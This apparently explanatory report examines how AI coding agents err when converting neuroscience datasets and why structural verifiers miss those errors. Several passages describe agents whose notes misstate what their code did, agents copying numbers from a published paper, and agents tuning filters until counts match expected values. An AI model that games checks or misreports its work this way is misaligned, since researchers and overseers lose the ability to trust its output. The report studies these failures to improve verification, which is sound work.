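Allen2P contains recordings of neural activity from mice watching images. Each image appears for 250 milliseconds and is followed by 500 milliseconds of grey screen. In its second trial, Claude Code averaged the activity over each 750-millisecond cycle, leaving one value per image. This merges about eight measurements into one for the slower of the dataset's two types of microscope, and about 23 for the faster one. The median experimental trial shrank from roughly 265 time bins to 12, or 0.044 of the reference. Zhang and Branson rated the decision incorrect because researchers could not use the result to study how activity rises and falls after an image appears.

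A matrix with 12 columns is as valid as one with 265, and the trial passed every structural check that applied to it. The mistake even raised its score on the decoder test. The table compares this trial with Claude Code's first trial, which kept the original frame rate and was rated "match" for that decision. All values are relative to the reference.

| Variable | Original frame rate | 750 ms averages |
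|---|---|---|
| Trial outcome | 0.908 | 0.979 |
| Running speed | 0.819 | 1.228 |
| Pupil diameter | 0.658 | 1.099 |
| Image name | 0.974 | 1.145 |
| Image change | 1.089 | 1.157 |

Averaging over the window reduces noise, and the image doesn't change during that time, so a decoder that only has to identify the image loses little accuracy. The same is probably true of other variables that change slowly. High decoding accuracy on these variables is therefore poor evidence that the time bins are suitable for other analyses.

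In its first trial, Codex made a less drastic choice, adding up the activity in 100-millisecond bins. Each bin holds about three frames from the fast microscope but usually only one, and occasionally two, from the slow one, so the size of a value depends partly on how many frames fall into the bin. Taking the mean would have avoided this. The rating was "concerning", but the layout is again valid.

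The check on the number of time bins flagged both trials, which had 0.044 and 0.325 times as many bins as the reference. However, a mismatch with the reference is not always an error. In Majnik2025, every agent's bins differed from the reference's but agreed with the analysis in the original paper, and Zhang and Branson left the statistic out of the score for that dataset.

### Simultaneous recordings split apart

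One of the microscopes in Allen2P can film up to eight layers of the brain at once. The Allen Observatory stores each layer in its own file and calls it an "experiment". Layers filmed together share a session number. The correct procedure is to group the files by that number and stack their neurons into one session. In all six trials, the agent made each file a separate session instead.

Suppose a mouse completes 300 experimental trials while a microscope films eight layers of 25 neurons each. This should be recorded as one session with 200 neurons and 300 trials. Splitting it by layer produces eight sessions with 25 neurons each and 2,400 trials in total, because every session repeats the same behaviour. An analysis that treats these sessions as independent would greatly overstate its evidence. Researchers would also have to undo the split before they could study how neurons in different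 layers fire together.

Each layer makes a valid session, with consistent matrices and the right variables and classes, but a layout rule can't show that two sessions took place at the same time.

The session count differed from the reference by more than the permitted 10% in all six trials. In five of them it was 14% to 16% below the reference. Splitting sessions can only raise the count, so the agent must also have left out some recordings in those trials. A reviewer who saw the low count would look for missing sessions and might never suspect that the agent had split the remaining ones. In a dataset with a different mix of recordings, the two errors could have cancelled out, bringing the count within tolerance.

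Strangely, every agent in this case had described the difference between experiments and sessions in its own notes. Codex's third trial even loaded both numbers for each file but didn't use the session number to combine the files. A reviewer who read only `CONVERSION_NOTES.md` would have been reassured. Reviewers can use the notes to find out what an agent knew, but they still have to check that the code applies it.

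### Most of the neurons left out

The Zhong2025 release contains every neuron the original authors detected, about four million in the reference solution. For some analyses, the original paper used only neurons that met certain criteria. Zhang and Branson think it is wrong to apply those criteria to a general-purpose dataset, since later users can make their own selection but can't recover neurons the agent discarded.

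Claude Code kept all detected neurons in each of its three trials, while Codex filtered them heavily and differently each time. Codex's rules relied on *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of how clearly a neuron's responses to two conditions differ.

| Codex trial | Neurons kept, relative to the reference | Rule | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | visual areas only, with tests of response to the corridor and *d′* | concerning |
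| 2 | 8.7% | visual cortex, with *d′* between rewarded and unrewarded conditions | concerning |
| 3 | 2.5% | certain higher visual areas only, mainly by *d′* between stimuli | incorrect |

The third trial omitted all data from the primary visual cortex, even though the experiment was about vision. The structure check can't detect this omission because the number of neurons may vary between sessions. The pairing and class-count checks also miss it because they examine the input and output variables, which are unaffected.

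The first-round prompt partly excuses Codex, because it told agents to match the original paper's processing and warned that their assessment would depend on it. The revised prompt relaxed this rule, but Claude Code still kept only 4.3% of the neurons in two of its three second-round trials on this dataset.

Selecting neurons this way can look like an improvement. In Codex's third trial, the decoder's accuracy was 2.07 times the reference's for the mouse's position and 1.2 times for the visual stimulus. If an agent keeps neurons because they respond differently to the stimuli, those stimuli will be easier to decode. The test is also partly circular if the agent chose the neurons using all the experimental trials, including those later set aside for testing.

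Neuron selection explains only part of the higher accuracy, though. The second-round trials that used 4.3% of the neurons were about 2.9 times as accurate as the reference on position, but Claude Code's other trial in that round kept all the neurons and was still 2.3 times as accurate. The reference is easy to beat on position because its accuracy is only 31%, and guessing gives 25%.

The total number of neurons gives much clearer evidence, but two of Claude Code's first-round trials were rated "ok" for this decision even though they kept 14% more neurons than the reference, above the 10% tolerance. A pass/fail result groups them with a trial that discarded 97.5% of its neurons, so a reviewer needs the size of the difference.

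### Noise sorted into tidy classes

For Chen2024, agents had to use video tracking to classify the height of the mouse's tongue as low, middle or high. The tracking software reports a position for every frame and the likelihood that the position is right. When the tongue is hidden, the likelihood drops and the position becomes very noisy. Occasionally the software tracks something else, and the tongue appears to jump across the picture.

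The agents used two cleaning steps. One replaces any position whose likelihood is below 0.9 with the session's average. The other detects impossibly fast movements and interpolates over them. Zhang and Branson regard the likelihood step as the minimum.

| Trial | Cleaning | Rating | Decoder accuracy relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | unlikely positions replaced by the average | ok | 1.232 |
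| Claude Code 2 | unlikely positions set to zero | ok | 1.146 |
| Claude Code 3 | looser likelihood limit of 0.5, nearest sample | concerning | 1.048 |
| Codex 1 | none, last raw sample in each time bin | concerning | 0.705 |
| Codex 2 | both steps | match | 1.185 |
| Codex 3 | both steps | match | 1.192 |

A range check on the original positions might have found the worst jumps, but the converted file contains only class codes. Even an absurd position becomes "low", "middle" or "high". Claude Code's first trial set the class boundaries at the 40th and 60th percentiles, and percentile boundaries spread even pure noise over all the classes. The codes are therefore still whole numbers in the permitted range, and the number of classes is unchanged.

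Decoder accuracy is more informative in this case than in the other five. The properly cleaned trials scored highest, the lightly cleaned one scored lower, and the uncleaned one was far behind. Comparing accuracy with the reference would still miss the fault in Claude Code's third trial, which scored above the reference despite its loose limit. Codex's first trial was also below the reference on the other three variables and kept only 57% of the experimental trials, so the tongue signal wasn't its only problem. Its low score gives a reviewer reason to look for a fault but doesn't identify which one.

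### The same agent on another day

In five of the six cases, at least one trial got the decision right, so most of these mistakes were not beyond the agents' ability. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Zhang and Branson compared each agent's best and worst ratings across its three trials on 169 of the rating questions. The two ratings differed by at least one grade on about a quarter of the questions, and by three grades, the distance from "match" to "incorrect", on roughly 5%.

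A second run is useful because if two conversions by the same agent keep different numbers of neurons, somebody has to find out why. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a conversion is correct, because all six trials split the Allen2P sessions in the same way, and all three of Claude Code's trials reversed the choice labels in Zhang2025.

Using the average of several trials as a reference can be even worse. In the earlier version of the paper, four datasets had no expert reference, so Zhang and Branson compared each trial with the average of all six. For Zhong2025, that average was low, about 2.4 million neurons, because Codex had discarded nearly all of the dataset's neurons. The Claude Code trial whose neuron count matched the later expert reference had 1.7 times the average and looked like an outlier. In Zhang2025, Claude Code had kept roughly seven to eight times as many neurons as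 the later reference, so the three Codex trials, all within 1% of that reference, had only 24% of the average.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in a different pipeline. The researchers divided the analysis of a fly experiment into seven stages, from tracking the animals in video to the final statistics. They ran each agent three times per task, and in 73% of agent-task combinations all three runs received the same verdict. They call the variation low, but the 73% includes tasks that every agent failed every time, such as tracking the flies' bodies. For tasks an agent could complete, the verdict probably changed between runs in more than 27% of combinations.

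Horstmann and colleagues also found that, in a full pipeline, agents often failed stages they had solved in isolation. For three of these stages, the tests didn't depend on the output of earlier ones, so inherited errors can't explain the decline. The length of the job seems to cause mistakes. This fits the pattern in data conversion, where agents can handle most decisions but rarely make all of them correctly.

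### Wrong results from working code in the social sciences

Agents also return complete output with wrong contents in the social sciences. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked for 221 specific results. They ran each agent three times and counted missing answers separately from wrong ones.

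| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Correct, of all tasks | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Correct, of tasks with an answer | 93.4% | 75.5% |
| Papers with every answer correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |

A test that only checked whether the agent had returned a result would have passed Claude Code every time, including on the 6.6% of tasks it got wrong. About one in four of the answers that Codex did return was wrong. Errors also add up within a paper, and Claude Code got at least one result wrong in 22% of papers. Building a new dataset leaves more room for error than these tasks did, because the agents had the original analysis code and only had to make it run, and Alizadeh and colleagues had excluded results they couldn't reproduce consistently themselves.

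Ten of the 221 tasks deliberately lacked essential data or code, and the right answer was to report that. Both agents recognised all ten. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, and the agents tended to report the number printed in the paper. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the same risk applies to data conversion. An agent that knows from the paper how many sessions to expect could reach that number without processing the right sessions.

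Errors in preparing data can also be hard to recognise in a finished study. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a system of AI agents carry out complete studies on four health and population datasets. Three expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without human checkpoints. The paper's failure categories include wrongly constructed variables, filtering mistakes and mismatched merges (tables joined incorrectly). Only one of the 72 failed runs had such an error as its main failure.

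The count may understate how often agents make such errors, for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues classified each failed run only by its most serious failure, so they didn't count a faulty merge if the agent also invented a reference. Second, the reviewers judged whether the question was feasible, whether the causal argument was credible and whether the text agreed with the estimates. A study can meet all three criteria even if it uses a badly merged table. For example, if a program attaches household income to every member of a household and then adds it up, it counts the income of a family of four four times. The table has no missing values, and the text can report the resulting estimate accurately.

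A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that data preparation matters more than the count implies. Zhu and colleagues kept the human checkpoints but let the language model write the data-processing code instead of using fixed programs, and the share of failed runs rose from 20% to 45%. Each condition had 20 runs, so the difference between four failures and nine could be due to chance.

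## How much a pass tells you

A researcher can read a structural check the way a doctor reads a medical test. A negative test is reassuring if most people with the disease test positive, and a pass is reassuring if most faulty datasets fail. The effect on one's confidence follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound datasets that pass ÷ share of faulty datasets that pass)*

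Suppose one in four of an agent's datasets is sound, so the odds that a given dataset is sound are 1 to 3. If 90% of the sound datasets pass a check and 30% of the faulty ones do, a sound dataset is three times as likely to pass as a faulty one. A pass therefore triples the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If faulty datasets pass as often as sound ones, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

### Pass rates across all trials

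Zhang and Branson list the result of every check for every trial but don't print totals. Adding up their tables gives the following counts.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Required files | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Layout | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Input variables matched | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| Output variables matched | 47 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Class counts | 25 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
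| Every structural check that applied | 25 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

The input check doesn't apply to the six trials on Allen2P, and six of the 42 first-round passes come from a comparison by hand.

In the first round, every trial, good or bad, passed the checks on files, layout and input variables, so passing any of them was no reason to prefer one trial to another. A run of 48 passes also doesn't show how well a check would catch a fault. These checks are still worth running because an agent can fail to deliver anything, as happened once in the second round.

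Only the class count split the trials into sizeable groups of passes and failures, so in both rounds passing every structural check meant almost the same as passing the class count. Many of the class count failures came from differences such as a separate class for missing data.

In the second round, all the failures on files, layout, input variables and output variables came from the halted Sosa2024 run, which also failed the class count. Grading agents by the number of failed checks would count that one fault five times.

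Even the perfect record on the file check holds only in the later version of the paper. In the earlier version, five of Claude Code's 24 trials failed that check, two on Sosa2024 and one each on Chen2024, Zhang2025 and Zhong2025. The converted datasets have nearly the same numbers of sessions and neurons in both versions, so these are probably the same runs scored under a different rule or with a corrected test. The five failures are also a likelier basis than the short prompts for Zhang and Branson's remark that agents most often left out the README.

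### Structural passes and end-to-end passes

Testing whether a structural pass predicts anything else requires a second outcome for each trial. The obvious choice is the end-to-end pass, which requires a trial to pass the structural checks, the dataset statistics and the decoder tests. This table, also computed from the paper's results, combines the two outcomes.

| | Passed end to end | Failed end to end | Total |
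|---|---|---|---|
| First round: passed every structural check | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| First round: failed at least one | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Second round: passed every structural check | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Second round: failed at least one | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In the first round, 11 of 48 trials (23%) passed end to end. Of the 25 trials with no structural failures, 10 (40%) did. A dataset that passed the structural checks was therefore more likely to pass end to end, but it was still more likely than not to fail something else.

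The formula gives the same result. Of the 11 trials that passed end to end, 10 had passed every structural check (91%), compared with 15 of the 37 that failed (41%). Dividing 91% by 41% gives about 2.2, and multiplying by this ratio raises the odds of an end-to-end pass from 11:37 to 10:15.

A failed structural check was more informative than a pass. Only one of the 23 trials with a failed check passed end to end, so a failure lowered the odds of an end-to-end pass by a factor of about six and a half.

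In the second round, the number of trials that passed every structural check rose from 25 to 36, while the number of end-to-end passes stayed at 11. The revised prompt probably explains much of the structural gain, since it listed the categories of several output variables. This made the class count easier to pass, but no more datasets passed everything else. As a result, passing every structural check raised the chance of an end-to-end pass only from 23% to 31%, and the fraction in the formula fell from 2.2 to 1.5. When instructions are revised to match the checks more closely, earlier pass rates no longer show how much a pass tells you.

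### Limits of the end-to-end measure

Part of this link should hold by definition, because an end-to-end pass includes the structural checks. But the overlap doesn't change the table, because the same trials pass when the end-to-end measure includes only dataset statistics and decoder accuracy. Nearly all the trials that failed a structural check also failed one of the other tests.

The exception is Claude Code's second trial on Chen2024 in the first round, which counts as an end-to-end pass even though it failed the class count. The first round had ten end-to-end passes under a strict reading of the definition. The discrepancy in the published totals for Sosa2024 doesn't affect the table, because the halted run failed either way.

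A more serious limit is that the 48 trials in each round come from eight datasets, with six trials on each. Trials on the same dataset tend to succeed or fail together, so the 48 results are not independent.

| Dataset | End-to-end passes, first round | Structural passes, second round | End-to-end passes, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen2P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lee2025 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Majnik2025 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
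| Sosa2024 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Chen2024 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Hasnain2024 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Zhang2025 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Zhong2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For four datasets in the second round, all six trials passed every structural check, so the checks couldn't distinguish them. On Allen2P, Hasnain2024 and Zhong2025, the structural results varied, but no trial passed end to end. On Sosa2024, the only trial that failed a structural check was the one that delivered no data. Within a single dataset, then, the structural results helped predict the end-to-end result only by flagging that trial. The rest of the link between structural and end-to-end passes in the pooled table comes from differences between datasets. A researcher usually has one dataset to convert, so a structural pass is weaker evidence for them than the pooled percentages suggest.

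The end-to-end measure also counts very different outcomes as the same kind of failure. In the second round, all six trials on Lee2025 passed every test except the one on the median number of time bins. Codex's three trials on Chen2024 failed only the decoder test for tongue height, where their accuracy was 4% to 6% below the reference's. By contrast, two of Codex's trials on Hasnain2024 contained only 12 of the reference's 44 sessions, yet both passed every structural check.

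The number of tests also affects how often trials pass. Majnik2025 has one output variable, and Zhang and Branson left out two of its five statistics, so a trial has to pass nine tests. A trial on Hasnain2024 has to pass sixteen. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all nine 63% of the time and all sixteen 44% of the time. The number of tests could therefore explain some of the gap in pass rates between these two datasets, even if the agents handled both equally well.

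A dataset can pass end to end and still be wrong. In the first round, one of the four passes on Majnik2025 came from a trial with a misaligned movement signal.

### A better yardstick

The process ratings avoid some of these problems because a person reviewed each decision instead of comparing totals. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Branson counted a trial as successful if every decision, apart from code efficiency, was rated at least "ok". A two-way table of structural passes against this measure would show how often a file passes the structural checks despite a bad decision.

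The paper's figures show the human ratings for all trials, and the released data include the verifier's output and the AI judges' verdicts for every trial. Someone could use these to build the table for both rounds, though for the second round it would rely on the AI judges, whose verdicts are less reliable.

The worked examples in the appendix allow a small version of this for one decision, whether the agent aligned the movement signal correctly. On that decision, the six first-round trials on Majnik2025 divide as follows.

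| | Aligned correctly | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every structural check | 3 | 2 |
| Failed a structural check | 1 | 0 |

The only trial that failed a structural check had the alignment right. It failed because its output variable didn't pair with the reference's, a problem unrelated to alignment. Six trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but there is no reason to expect the checks to catch misalignment much more often in a larger sample, since none of them compares the timing of two signals.

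The overall mistake rate, about 3.3 per trial, supports the same conclusion. If mistakes were spread randomly across trials, a share of e^−3.3, or about two of the 48, would have none. Mistakes do cluster, and some affect only the code's speed, so more trials than that probably have sound data. But eleven flawless trials would require a lot of clustering, so several of the eleven end-to-end passes probably contain a mistake that the outcome metrics missed.

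Raters can also disagree, especially about mistakes. Branson accepted 94.5% of the decisions Zhang had accepted, but agreed with only about 60% of Zhang's mistake ratings. Each trial has roughly 26 decisions, so one disputed rating can turn a successful trial into a failed one. The share of decisions rated at least "ok" is therefore a steadier measure than a verdict on the whole trial.

### Testing a verifier before relying on it

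A verifier's developer can learn what it can detect much sooner by running it on datasets whose quality is already known than by waiting for 48 trials.

The reference solution should pass every check. If it fails, either the verifier has a bug or a threshold is too tight. Harbor's guide for bringing an existing benchmark into its framework calls for developers to identify the reference solutions before writing any code, and later to record how the new scores compare with the original ones. Harbor's version of the guide for AI agents includes considering whether a language model could generate a reference if none exists. A generated reference would be enough to find bugs in the verifier, but it would be risky as a standard of comparison because the model could misread the data in the same way as the agent under test and agree with its wrong answer.

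Running a check on the reference is most useful when the check's result is partly random. Decoder accuracy depends on how the data are split into training and test sets, so Zhang and Branson retrained the reference decoder on 20 random splits and set the pass mark 4.5 standard deviations below the average. If the results are normally distributed, the reference itself would almost never fail. With a pass mark two standard deviations below the average, it would fail on 2.3% of runs for each variable, so a dataset with six independent output variables would have a 13% chance of at least one failure even with nothing wrong in the data.

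However, testing the verifier on the reference can't show whether the verifier is too strict, because the reference always agrees with itself. The developer also needs a second correct solution based on different choices. A colleague could write one, or the developer could use an agent's dataset after an expert has reviewed and accepted every decision in it. Any check this second solution fails is a false alarm. In the earlier version of Zhang and Branson's paper, four trials on Majnik2025 failed the input check in this way, over the choice between seconds and minutes.

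Finally, the developer can copy the reference, put one known error into each copy and see which checks detect it. Suppose the reference has one input variable, the time in minutes since a cue, and two output variables, running speed (slow, medium or fast) and lick side (left or right). The table gives the expected results for six such errors, with a dash where a check has nothing to test because an earlier one failed.

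| Seeded error | Files | Layout | Variable matching | Class counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the converted dataset | fail | – | – | – |
| Cut the last time bin from the outputs only | pass | fail | – | – |
| Remove lick side and all its labels | pass | pass | fail | – |
| Merge "medium" and "fast" | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Swap the codes for "left" and "right" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
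| Shift running speed by ten time bins | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Each check catches one error, and together they catch four of the six. They miss the swapped codes because of how variable matching compares the values of an output variable. It works out what share of the data falls into each class, then sorts these shares by size before comparing them with the reference's, without regard to which class each share belongs to.

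Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires sound copies. For example, the copies could be the unchanged reference, one with its output variables in a different order, one with time in seconds, and one with a third lick class for "no lick". The first two pass. The third would fail variable matching for the same reason as in Majnik2025, and the fourth would fail the class count, so the false-alarm rate would be 50%.

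Half of the sound copies and a third of the faulty ones passed, so the fraction in the formula is 1.5, and a pass is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. But that result depends on the choice of errors. Suppose that in real use, 10% of an agent's faulty datasets lack a variable or merge two classes, and the other 90% have swapped codes or shifted signals. The same checks would then catch only 10% of the faulty datasets. If they still rejected half of the sound ones, the fraction would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and a pass would make it slightly less likely that a dataset is sound. This can happen when a verifier mainly penalises defensible differences from the reference.

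Seeded errors should come from mistakes that agents have made, such as spreading a signal evenly over missing frames or copying the instructed side into the lick label. A result for each type of error is more useful than one overall rate, because a researcher who knows that the verifier can't detect a time shift can check for one by hand.

It helps to seed the same error at several sizes. Under the benchmark's 10% tolerance, a copy of Sosa2024 passes if it lacks 15 of the 152 sessions and fails if it lacks 16. The developer should decide whether losing 15 sessions is scientifically acceptable before choosing the tolerance.

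Passing a few sound datasets doesn't prove that a check has a low false-alarm rate. If 20 independently made sound datasets all pass, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Valid and correct output in other benchmarks

In the social-science tasks of Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of tasks that Codex answered correctly was about 20 percentage points lower than the share it answered at all. The gap is wider in data conversion, where 47 of the 48 second-round trials delivered a valid file but 11 passed every outcome metric. However, a conversion trial has to get many things right at once, while each social-science task required a single result.

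Other benchmarks base their main score on correct results alone. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 275 data-science tasks in a working desktop environment, with a separate program to evaluate each task. These programs test the final values, charts and model performance, so code that merely runs does not pass. The best of 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but how the team tested its evaluators is still instructive.

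One expert wrote each task and its evaluator, and a second checked the instructions, ran the task with a baseline agent and tested whether the evaluator was correct. Both approved the first version in 86% of cases. The other 14%, or about 39 tasks, needed changes to the instructions, the evaluator or the software environment, even though experienced data scientists had written both the tasks and their tests. Rahman and colleagues don't count faulty evaluators separately, so the share of tasks with a faulty evaluator may be much smaller than 14%.

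Huang checked whether the verifier was rejecting correct answers because of their format. Every task in that study ran with several versions of the prompt, so Huang collected the cases where a model passed under one version and failed under another, and read the verifier's messages. The failures were real errors. This audit is sensible and takes little work, but it misses correct answers that a verifier rejects under every version of the prompt, because the result never changes. Reading a sample of the tasks that every model failed would check for such cases.

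The clearest measurements of false passes come from web tasks, such as booking a table or putting a product in a shopping cart, where the verifier is usually a language model that looks at screenshots of the agent's work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of three such verifiers with human labels. WebVoyager, an older verifier, accepted at least 45% of the runs that people had labelled as failures. WebJudge accepted at least 22%, and the paper's own verifier accepted between 1% and 8%.

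These rates strongly affect how much a pass tells you. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs and a verifier accepts all the successful ones. If the verifier's false-pass rate is 45%, only 49% of the accepted runs are real successes. At 22% the share rises to 66%, and at 5% to 90%. The structural checks in Zhang and Branson's benchmark had false-pass rates of 41% in the first round and 68% in the second, measured on trials that failed end to end. Those checks were never meant to judge a whole dataset, but a researcher who treats a structural pass as approval is using them that way.

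Rosset and colleagues score each run twice, for how well the agent worked and for whether the user got the desired result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't get past gets full marks for its work and fails on the result. The result matters more for a dataset, but having both scores would help distinguish an agent that stopped because a source file was missing from one that never looked for it.

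They also describe two reasons verifiers reject correct work. A language model writing the grading criteria often adds requirements that are not in the task. Criteria can also depend on each other, so that one early mistake loses points several times, much as the halted Sosa2024 run failed five checks for one reason. They attribute about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with people to better criteria alone.

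That improvement took an expert 32 experiments over three weeks, with the verifier compared against human labels after each change. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), rose from near zero to about 0.7. An AI agent that started from nothing needed about a day but levelled off at around 0.55. When it started from the expert's best version, it improved on the expert's score. This suggests that a laboratory building its own verifier should have a person decide what to check and then let an agent tune the details. It should keep some labelled examples out of the tuning, so that the final score doesn't just measure how well the verifier fits the cases used to build it.

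A check that did well on someone else's data still needs such a test. WebVoyager reported that its verifier agreed with human labels 85% of the time on 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same verifier accepted at least 45% of the failed runs in the later comparison, which used different agents and tasks.

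## What to check once the structure passes

Once a file passes the structural checks, a reviewer can check its contents. Some of these checks take a few lines of code and run in seconds, while others need an expert to read the agent's decisions one by one. It makes sense to run the quick ones first, because a dataset that is missing a third of its sessions needs repair before anyone studies the code behind it.

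### Counting what is in the file

Zhang and Branson's verifier compares five statistics with the reference solution: the numbers of subjects (here, mice), sessions, experimental trials and neurons, and the median trial duration. The written rule requires the number of subjects to match exactly and the other four statistics to agree within 10%. In the first round, the agents' datasets passed 161 of 228 of these comparisons.

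The published results are more lenient than the rule. In the second round, two trials on Zhang2025 count as end-to-end passes even though each contains 136 mice and the reference has 135. The published totals only add up if the 10% tolerance also applies to subjects. Requiring an exact match would reduce that round's end-to-end passes from 11 to nine. The extra mouse hardly affects the decoder, but it is worth checking because the expert may have left that animal out, or the agent may have counted one animal twice under two spellings of its name.

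The verifier measures duration in time bins, which can mislead. If the agent uses 100-millisecond bins and the expert used 50-millisecond ones, the agent's data will have half as many bins for the same experimental trial. This probably explains why Codex's three second-round trials on Lee2025 had exactly a third of the reference's bins while keeping every session, experimental trial and neuron. Comparing durations in seconds would distinguish coarser bins from lost recording time.

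It also helps to consider the statistics together. In the first round, every dataset made from Majnik2025 had half as many trials as the reference, each with twice as many bins. The total number of bins was the same, so the agents had probably kept the whole recording and divided it into longer trials. Counting the neurons in each session separately also exposes errors that cancel out in the total.

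A reviewer can often find a better tolerance than a flat 10%. The raw files determine the numbers of mice and sessions, so these should match exactly, apart from exclusions that the agent lists with a reason. The number of neurons depends on a quality criterion, and several criteria may be defensible. If the laboratory's usual criterion keeps 9,000 neurons, a lenient one 9,600 and a strict one 8,700, the tolerance should run from about 3% below the usual number to 7% above it. A flat 10% would also accept 8,100 neurons, which none of these criteria produces.

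When several trials deviate from the reference in the same way, the cause is more likely a difference in rules than an accident. In five of the six first-round trials on Hasnain2024, the agent kept 26% more neurons than the reference. The reviewer should compare the agent's quality criteria with those of the reference before searching for a bug.

### Expected values without a reference

A researcher without an expert solution can take expected values from the paper, the raw files and the original analysis code. The benchmark's main prompt requires the agent to do this. The agent must copy each expected number into its notes with a quotation from the paper, and later fill in a table comparing the paper, the code, the raw data and the converted data.

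A number in the paper may describe only the animals or neurons in one analysis. The raw files may include recordings that the laboratory considered unusable, and the released code may be newer or older than the published results. A number is fairly reliable if all three sources agree on it, and a disagreement often shows which exclusion rule the reviewer needs to find.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to reproduce a paper's published tables. The system writes analysis code from the paper's methods section, runs it and has a language model score how well the results match the published table, from 0 to 100. It revises the code until the score reaches 95 or the attempts run out. A persistent mismatch can reveal a coding error or a data preparation step that the paper never described.

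Revising until the numbers match is risky, though, because a wrong rule can produce the right number. Suppose the paper reports 9,000 neurons, and an agent tries three filters and keeps the one that leaves 9,012. The count then agrees with the paper because the agent chose the filter for that purpose. The benchmark's prompt encourages this by instructing agents to revise the script until all statistics are consistent with the reference texts. A reviewer can guard against it by checking the dataset against a number that the paper doesn't report, such as one mouse's reward rate, computed directly from the raw files. Zhang and Branson suggest that laboratories could also help by publishing expected statistics and targets for sanity checks along with their data.

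### Rules that connect two variables

Counts don't change when the agent mislabels a variable, but the variable's relation to other variables often does. Suppose a mouse sees a picture on the left or right and gets water only if it chooses that side. Every rewarded trial should then show a choice on the picture's side, but none will if the agent reversed the choice labels.

| Labels | Choice in the file | Reward | No reward |
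|---|---|---|---|
| correct | on the stimulus side | 80 | 0 |
| correct | on the other side | 0 | 20 |
| reversed | on the stimulus side | 0 | 20 |
| reversed | on the other side | 80 | 0 |

This check takes a few lines of code and could have exposed the reversed labels in Zhang2025. The output variables of that dataset include the choice but not the reward, so a reviewer may have to get the reward from the raw files. That is also safer, because an agent could have calculated the reward from its own faulty choice labels. The check fails if the agent reverses both the choice and the stimulus side, because the labels then agree with the reward again. Someone therefore has to compare at least one label with something outside the dataset, such as a video that shows the mouse turning left.

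Other datasets allow similar rules:

- In Hasnain2024, the side the mouse licked must differ from the instructed side whenever the mouse made an error, which would expose the copied labels.
- In Allen2P, two sessions from the same mouse shouldn't have identical running speeds throughout. If they do, the agent has probably split one recording into two.
- In Sosa2024, the distance to the reward must fit the mouse's position and the reward's location.
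- In Zhang2025, wheel speed and motion energy should rise at about the same moment. If they coincide at the start of a session but not at the end, one of them has drifted.

Majnik2025 is the dataset with a known misalignment problem, but it has only one movement signal, so a reviewer can't run the last kind of test on it.

Real experiments have exceptions, such as free drops of water to keep a mouse motivated, so the share of trials that break a rule is more useful than a pass or fail. A few scattered exceptions are usually harmless, but the same number concentrated in one session suggests a problem with that session.

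### Comparing values with the raw files

In a spot check, the reviewer picks a value from the converted file and compares it with the raw data. The benchmark's main prompt requires at least one such check each for the neural data, the inputs and the outputs. Its example is the activity of neuron 3 at time point 10 of experimental trial 5. The code that fetches the raw value must be independent of the conversion script, or it will repeat the script's mistakes.

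Spot checks can find shifted rows and swapped neurons, which leave every count unchanged. If a fault affects a share *f* of the values, *n* random checks find it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Five checks have a 97% chance of finding a fault that affects half of the values, but it takes about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one that affects 5% of them.

Choosing which places to check works better than picking them at random. Good choices are the last bin of a trial, the moments after a gap in the recording, and trials where the animal made a mistake. If a mouse errs on 10% of trials, 20 random checks still have a 12% chance of missing the copied lick label in Hasnain2024, while a single check on an error trial finds it. For a slow signal such as pupil size, the reviewer should pick moments of rapid change. At other times, neighbouring bins have nearly the same value, so a shifted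 copy would match.

Numbers can also match by accident. In *MBABench* (2026), which tests agents on finance spreadsheets, one agent arrived at the expected value only because the quarterly figures were close together. The comparison method can also cause false matches. The prompt recommends `allclose`, a function in the Python library NumPy that by default ignores differences below 0.00000001. That suits most signals, but recordings of a tiny electric current stored in amperes may consist entirely of smaller values, and then any two would match.

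An independently written check doesn't help if its author shares the misunderstanding. One of Claude Code's scripts for Zhang2025 contains the incorrect comment that −1 means "left". An agent with that belief would read −1 in the raw file, expect "left" in the converted one and find it there. Codex avoided the mistake in all three trials by looking up the convention in the source code of the laboratory's own software. A spot check on a label should therefore include a source for what each value means.

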